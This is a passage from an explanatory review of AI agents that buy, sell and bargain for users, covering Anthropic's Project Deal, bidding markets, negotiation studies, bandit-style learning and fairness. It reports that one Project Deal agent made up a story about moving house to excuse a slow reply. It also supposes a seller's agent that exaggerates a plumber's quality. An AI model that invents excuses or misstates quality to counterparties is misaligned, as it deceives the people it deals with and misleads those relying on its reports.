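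An agent in this market is more likely to be accepted if it charges less. Under the platform's scoring rule, halving the price raises an agent's score as much as a 59% higher reputation does. GPT-OSS-120B relied heavily on low prices, winning jobs at an average of 55% of the client's budget, and took the largest share of the market, 15.0%. GPT-5 took 14.2% at an average of 74% of the budget, although its win rate was 59%, compared with 93% for GPT-OSS-120B. Llama 4 Maverick took only 3.7%, less than either fixed rule.

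Prices make learning from refusals harder, because an agent that fails to win a job may have asked too much, had too weak a reputation or been unlucky. Showing agents the winning prices from the previous round gave them better information, but they used it to undercut each other. Across several versions of the market, average winning bids late in the run fell from 71% of the budget to 61%.

Chiu and colleagues also tested a prompt that told GPT-5 agents to assess their own competitiveness, study their rivals and plan ahead. These agents took 14.3% of the market on average, compared with 9.7% for agents told only to reason step by step. A further test varied the parts of the prompt separately. Including the instruction to study rivals raised average market share from 11% to 14%.

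This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, whose models played worse when told to think about opponents, but the best strategy depends on opponents in only one of the two markets. In deferred acceptance with students proposing, a student does best by ranking honestly whatever the others do, so thinking about them can only distract. In a bidding market, the right price depends on what rivals charge.

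When one agent gains market share, its competitors lose it. Chiu and colleagues show that an agent can benefit from studying its rivals when some of them aren't doing the same. If every agent used the prompt, their average share couldn't rise, and they might just bid each other's prices down.

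## Marketplaces where AI agents act for users

In 2026, AI companies began offering personal agents to the general public on a large scale. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September for its more expensive subscriptions. On December 2, it opened them to people paying $20 a month, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). One use OpenAI gives is watching several websites for a suitable apartment (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, 2026). Meta offers a rival agent, Muse, for free.

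Wide access doesn't show how often these agents make deals, and some purchases still need the user's consent. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a ChatGPT feature called Wallet that completes a purchase once the user approves it. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). A company paid this way earns no commission while its agent keeps looking, so it has a reason to prefer quick deals. In Magentic Marketplace, by contrast, customers lost out because their agents made mistakes, not because of conflicts of interest.

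### Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings without asking anyone for approval. In December 2025, 69 of the AI company's employees each spent less than ten minutes telling its model, Claude, what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the workplace chat service Slack.

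Four copies of the market ran at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, represented every participant. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants learned of this difference only after answering a survey. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants exchanged the goods from it afterwards. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

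The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
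| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

If the seller switches from Haiku to Opus and the buyer from Opus to Haiku, the two price effects add up to $5.13, about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. In one case, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. Anthropic warns that the price effects may be overestimated, because agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may have found better opportunities.

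Users didn't seem to notice the difference. They gave deals by Opus an average fairness rating of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Anthropic also showed them what they would have bought and sold in each market and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

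That ranking is weak evidence, since a test on 28 people would usually miss a real preference of only 60 to 40. The fairness ratings are more convincing, because they covered many deals and were almost identical. People might also miss a bad price because $35 for a ruby looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know that another agent could have got $65.

### Who writes the instructions

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference in Project Deal. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews.

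Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, found that instructions mattered a lot and that better models made little difference. Each participant wrote instructions for an agent selling a used Toyota Camry and for an agent buying it. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. Everyone had the same information and the same goal, and could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Ellmo, a company that summarises the study, reports 299 participants, plus 304 people who bargained for themselves.

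The agents' results varied at least as much as those of the people who bargained for themselves. The wording of the prompts explained 63% of the variation. Participants' characteristics, including gender and personality, explained about 17%, although the agents had no access to them. Some of these effects were the reverse of those found when people bargained with each other. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well *machine fluency*, and expect it to become a new source of inequality.

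The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic turned everyone's short interview into a prompt, which probably evened out differences in how well people could write one. Anthropic also tested only one kind of instruction. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, warmth was associated with better results, so aggressiveness may be the wrong thing to ask for.

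### Uneven bargaining between models

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models, all now outdated, negotiate over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew the buyer's budget. When buying from DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than another copy of DeepSeek-R1 did. When selling to it, they got 7% to 14% less than another copy did.

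The paper describes the sellers' losses as lower profit, but its figures are for sale prices, and profit falls by a much larger percentage. If a product costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a price 14% lower cuts the profit from $20 to $6. The average payment was around $1.4 million, so the paper's percentages mostly reflect real estate.

Some agents lost money by ignoring their instructions. The prompt told buyers not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many revealed it early. Sellers then sometimes asked for more than the retail price, and the buyers accepted. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in about 12% of cases, compared with about 2% for GPT-4.1. This was partly because some budgets were below the seller's cost, in which case the buyer should have walked away.

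Agents with generous budgets also bargained less. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budget levels. A user who sets a high limit to give an agent some freedom may therefore pay more for the same product.

### How far the bandit model applies

These experiments are mainly about bargaining over price, which the basic model of players and arms leaves out. The table compares the model's conditions with those in marketplaces where AI agents act for users.

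| Condition in the bandit model | Does it hold? | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | For regular services, but not for one-off sales | A trial brings the user no later benefit, so the agent must learn before the deal or from other users' results |
| Scarce counterparties | For workers, homes and second-hand goods, but not for most mass-produced goods | Agents don't displace each other, so each faces an ordinary bandit problem |
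| Noisy value | For the quality of work, but much less for standard products | One trial or a product description is enough, and repeated sampling is a waste |
| Binding rejection | Only when a refusal comes too late to ask someone else | An agent can ask its favourite first and then move down its list, with less need to predict who will accept |
| No communication | Rarely | An agent can ask about quality and availability, but the answers may be false |
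| No prices | Rarely, outside dating, school places and work at fixed rates | A refusal may mean only that the offer was too low, and bargaining skill affects who gains |

Agents in a marketplace can therefore face the problems that make learning difficult, such as scarce workers of uncertain quality, but they can also have tools that the model's players lack, and these tools create new problems.

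### Messages that cost almost nothing

An agent can apply for a thousand jobs or ask a hundred plumbers for quotes with almost no effort from its user. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, warn that if everyone does this, employers will have to screen far more applications and may choose worse candidates. Employers also learn less from each application, because applying no longer takes the effort that would show real interest.

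Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulation in which customers' agents message contractors. When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, their reply rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. At a 2% reply rate, an agent would need to send about 50 messages to get one reply, up from about two. Contractors must have sent far fewer replies in total, because the extra requests alone would have lowered the rate only to about 10%. The exact figures depend heavily on the simulation's design.

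Congestion makes it harder to learn who will accept an offer. If a contractor never reads a message, their silence doesn't show whether they want the job. An agent that counts silence as refusal will give up on contractors who would have said yes, much as the women in Das and Kamenica's dating market gave up on the second-best man.

Shahidi and colleagues suggest that platforms could charge for messages or limit their number. In the contractor simulation, introducing prices recovered most of the lost welfare. Agents could also make deferred acceptance practical in more markets. People find it hard to rank thousands of options, but an agent could produce a ranking from a written description of what its user wants. Each agent would then submit one list instead of sending many messages. Hoshino and colleagues' agents reached stable matchings more often by submitting lists than by negotiating.

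AI agents can also benefit people who aren't using them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Groups whose players could hand their turn to an AI agent achieved about 62% of the greatest possible gain, compared with 54% for groups without AI. Roughly half of the improvement went to players who weren't using the agent, because they received better offers. However, the improvement was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and groups of three are too small to become congested.

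### Asking instead of trying

Agents can talk before they match, which could replace some trial and error. In Mirfakhar and colleagues' model, interviews let players keep learning without giving up any matches. But the model assumes interviews are accurate on average, and conversations between agents may not be.

Suppose plumber A's work is worth 0.5 more to a user than plumber B's, but B's agent exaggerates the quality of B's work by 0.6. The user's agent will then prefer B, the worse plumber, however many questions it asks, because more answers reduce random noise but not a consistent bias. It needs results from finished jobs to discover its mistake.

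Agents can also give false answers when they have nothing to gain. In Project Deal, two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One of them apologised for its slow reply and made up a story about moving into a new home.

Conversation seems more useful for learning about willingness. A plumber can explain whether a refusal means "not this week" or "not for this client", which a bare rejection doesn't show. Agents might also ask questions that their users would avoid. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who wants to ask about maternity leave but worries about how the employer will react. If both sides agree in advance that their agents will ask every legally permitted question, the employer can't infer anything from the question about maternity leave.

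### Errors in representing the user

An agent may choose badly because it has misunderstood its own user. One agent in Project Deal judged its user's taste well but didn't know what he already owned, and it bought him exactly the same snowboard he had.

*Artificial Intelligence Clones* (Liang, 2025) studies how much such errors reduce the value of searching among many candidates. In the model, each person is a point in k-dimensional space, with one dimension for each attribute. The user is at the centre of a ball with radius 1, other people are spread evenly through it, and the user wants to match with the closest person. Meeting someone in person reveals their true distance from the user. An AI platform compares AI versions of the user and the candidates, each with random errors in every attribute, and picks the candidate whose AI version is closest to the user's.

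With one attribute, the closest of m people met in person is on average 1/(m + 1) away. An AI search with unlimited candidates will find someone whose AI version matches the user's exactly, but if the AI versions' errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the real person will still be about 0.056 away on average. The user can do slightly better by meeting 17 people in person. Improving the AI search further would take more accurate AI versions, not more candidates.

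Liang proved that when people have enough attributes, meeting two of them beats an unlimited AI search. In a simulation with 10,000 AI candidates, this happened at about 150 attributes. With that many attributes, however, neither method helps much. A randomly chosen person is on average 0.9934 away, and the closer of two is 0.9901 away. The result therefore mostly shows how hard it is to find a close match on so many independent attributes. It has little bearing on hiring a plumber, where a few qualities such as punctuality and workmanship matter most.

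Another of Liang's results could matter with far fewer attributes. Suppose two groups are equally large and equally suitable for the user, but the platform has more data about the first, so its AI versions of those people are more accurate. The errors have a variance of 0.05 for the user and the first group, and 0.15 for the second. In a very large pool, by Liang's formula, the chance that the user's match comes from the first group is 52% with two attributes, 84% with ten and 99% with 20, because the platform is less likely to recognise a good match in the second group.

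In Liang's model, whoever the platform picks always accepts the match, and there is only one search. In a repeated market, an agent could use the user's reaction to each match to correct its estimates of both the user and the counterparty.

### Booking a plumber every week

Suppose several companies that manage rental homes each use an agent to book a plumber every Monday at a fixed hourly rate. This is close to the bandit model. The same companies and plumbers deal with each other repeatedly, and a plumber can take only one job each Monday. One repair is a noisy sign of a plumber's quality, and a refusal on Monday morning may leave a tenant without water until Tuesday.

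Suppose one plumber's average job is worth 0.5 more to company 1 than another's, and the value of each job varies with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent alternates between the two, it has about a 4% chance of ranking them wrongly after a year. With ten plumbers, the agent sees only about five jobs from each in a year, and the chance of ranking two such plumbers wrongly is 21%. Pooling several companies' results would speed up the learning.

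These trials can be expensive for other users. Suppose plumbers prefer company 1 because it pays sooner, and the better of two plumbers is worth only $5 a week more to company 1 than the other. The other plumber normally works for company 2, which loses $80 a week if it has to use someone else. If company 1's agent books that plumber for 10 of the first 20 weeks, company 1 loses $50 and company 2 loses $800. Company 1's agent gets a plumber every week, so it has no sign that anything is wrong.

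A provider that acts for both companies could schedule the trials for weeks when company 2 needs no repairs. If the loss is unavoidable, the provider can at least decide how to divide it, as in Xu and colleagues' schedules. Agents from rival providers would have to agree first.

Talking would let the agents ask on Friday who is free on Monday and avoid most collisions, but they still couldn't be sure how good a plumber's work is. Flexible prices would do more to protect company 2, which could offer its usual plumber up to $80 extra to stay. Company 1's agent probably wouldn't pay that much for a trial, because it has so little to gain.

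### Selling one used bicycle

The bandit model fits one-off sales poorly. In two of Project Deal's markets, the same buyer bought the same broken folding bicycle from the same seller, for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

The seller has only one bicycle, so its agent can't try out a buyer and use what it learns in the next sale. The agent also has little to learn about the value of a match, because $65 is worth the same from anyone who pays. A buyer who is unsure about the bicycle's condition can inspect it instead of buying several. If a buyer refuses, the seller's agent can ask someone else within seconds. The important decisions are how much to ask for, when to accept and how long to wait, and theories of bargaining and search explain these better than a model of repeated matching does.

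The $27 price difference only moves money from buyer to seller, and the same person gets the bicycle either way, so the market as a whole loses nothing. The market does lose value if an agent bargains so hard that a worthwhile sale falls through. In the experiment by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini earned the highest profit rate of any seller but closed so few deals that it made less total profit than the best models.

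A provider that handles thousands of bicycle sales could still learn by trial, for example by testing higher asking prices for some sellers and using the results to advise later ones. The sellers in the test would risk losing a buyer, and most would not benefit from the results because they would have no second bicycle to sell.

### Two sources of unfairness

A company might pay too much for a plumber because its agent bargains badly, or lose its usual plumber because another company's agent is trying out alternatives. Experiments have measured the first kind of unfairness, finding that users of weaker models got worse prices in Project Deal and in the negotiations between DeepSeek-R1 and weaker models, and that people who wrote weaker instructions got worse results in the used-car experiment. The disadvantage from bad bargaining should mostly disappear if everyone has an equally capable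 agent and equally good instructions.

The unfairness from exploration is still an inference from theory. Project Deal couldn't have shown it, because people exchanged the goods only after the market closed, so the agents never learned how good a purchase was. The other two experiments were separate negotiations between one buyer and one seller, so there was no third party to displace. Liang's prediction about people with little data is also theoretical.

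Giving every user an equally good agent wouldn't remove the cost of exploration. In the plumbing example, company 2 loses $800 even if both companies use the same model with the same instructions, because plumbers prefer company 1. Equal access to strong models could therefore make prices fairer and still leave some users paying for what other users' agents learn.

Researchers could measure this loss by running a repeated market in which every user has the same model, prices are fixed, and the researchers choose the true value of each match. In a second market, the agents would know those values from the start. Comparing each user's results in the two markets would show how much that user gained or lost from having to learn them, and whether low-priority users lost more.
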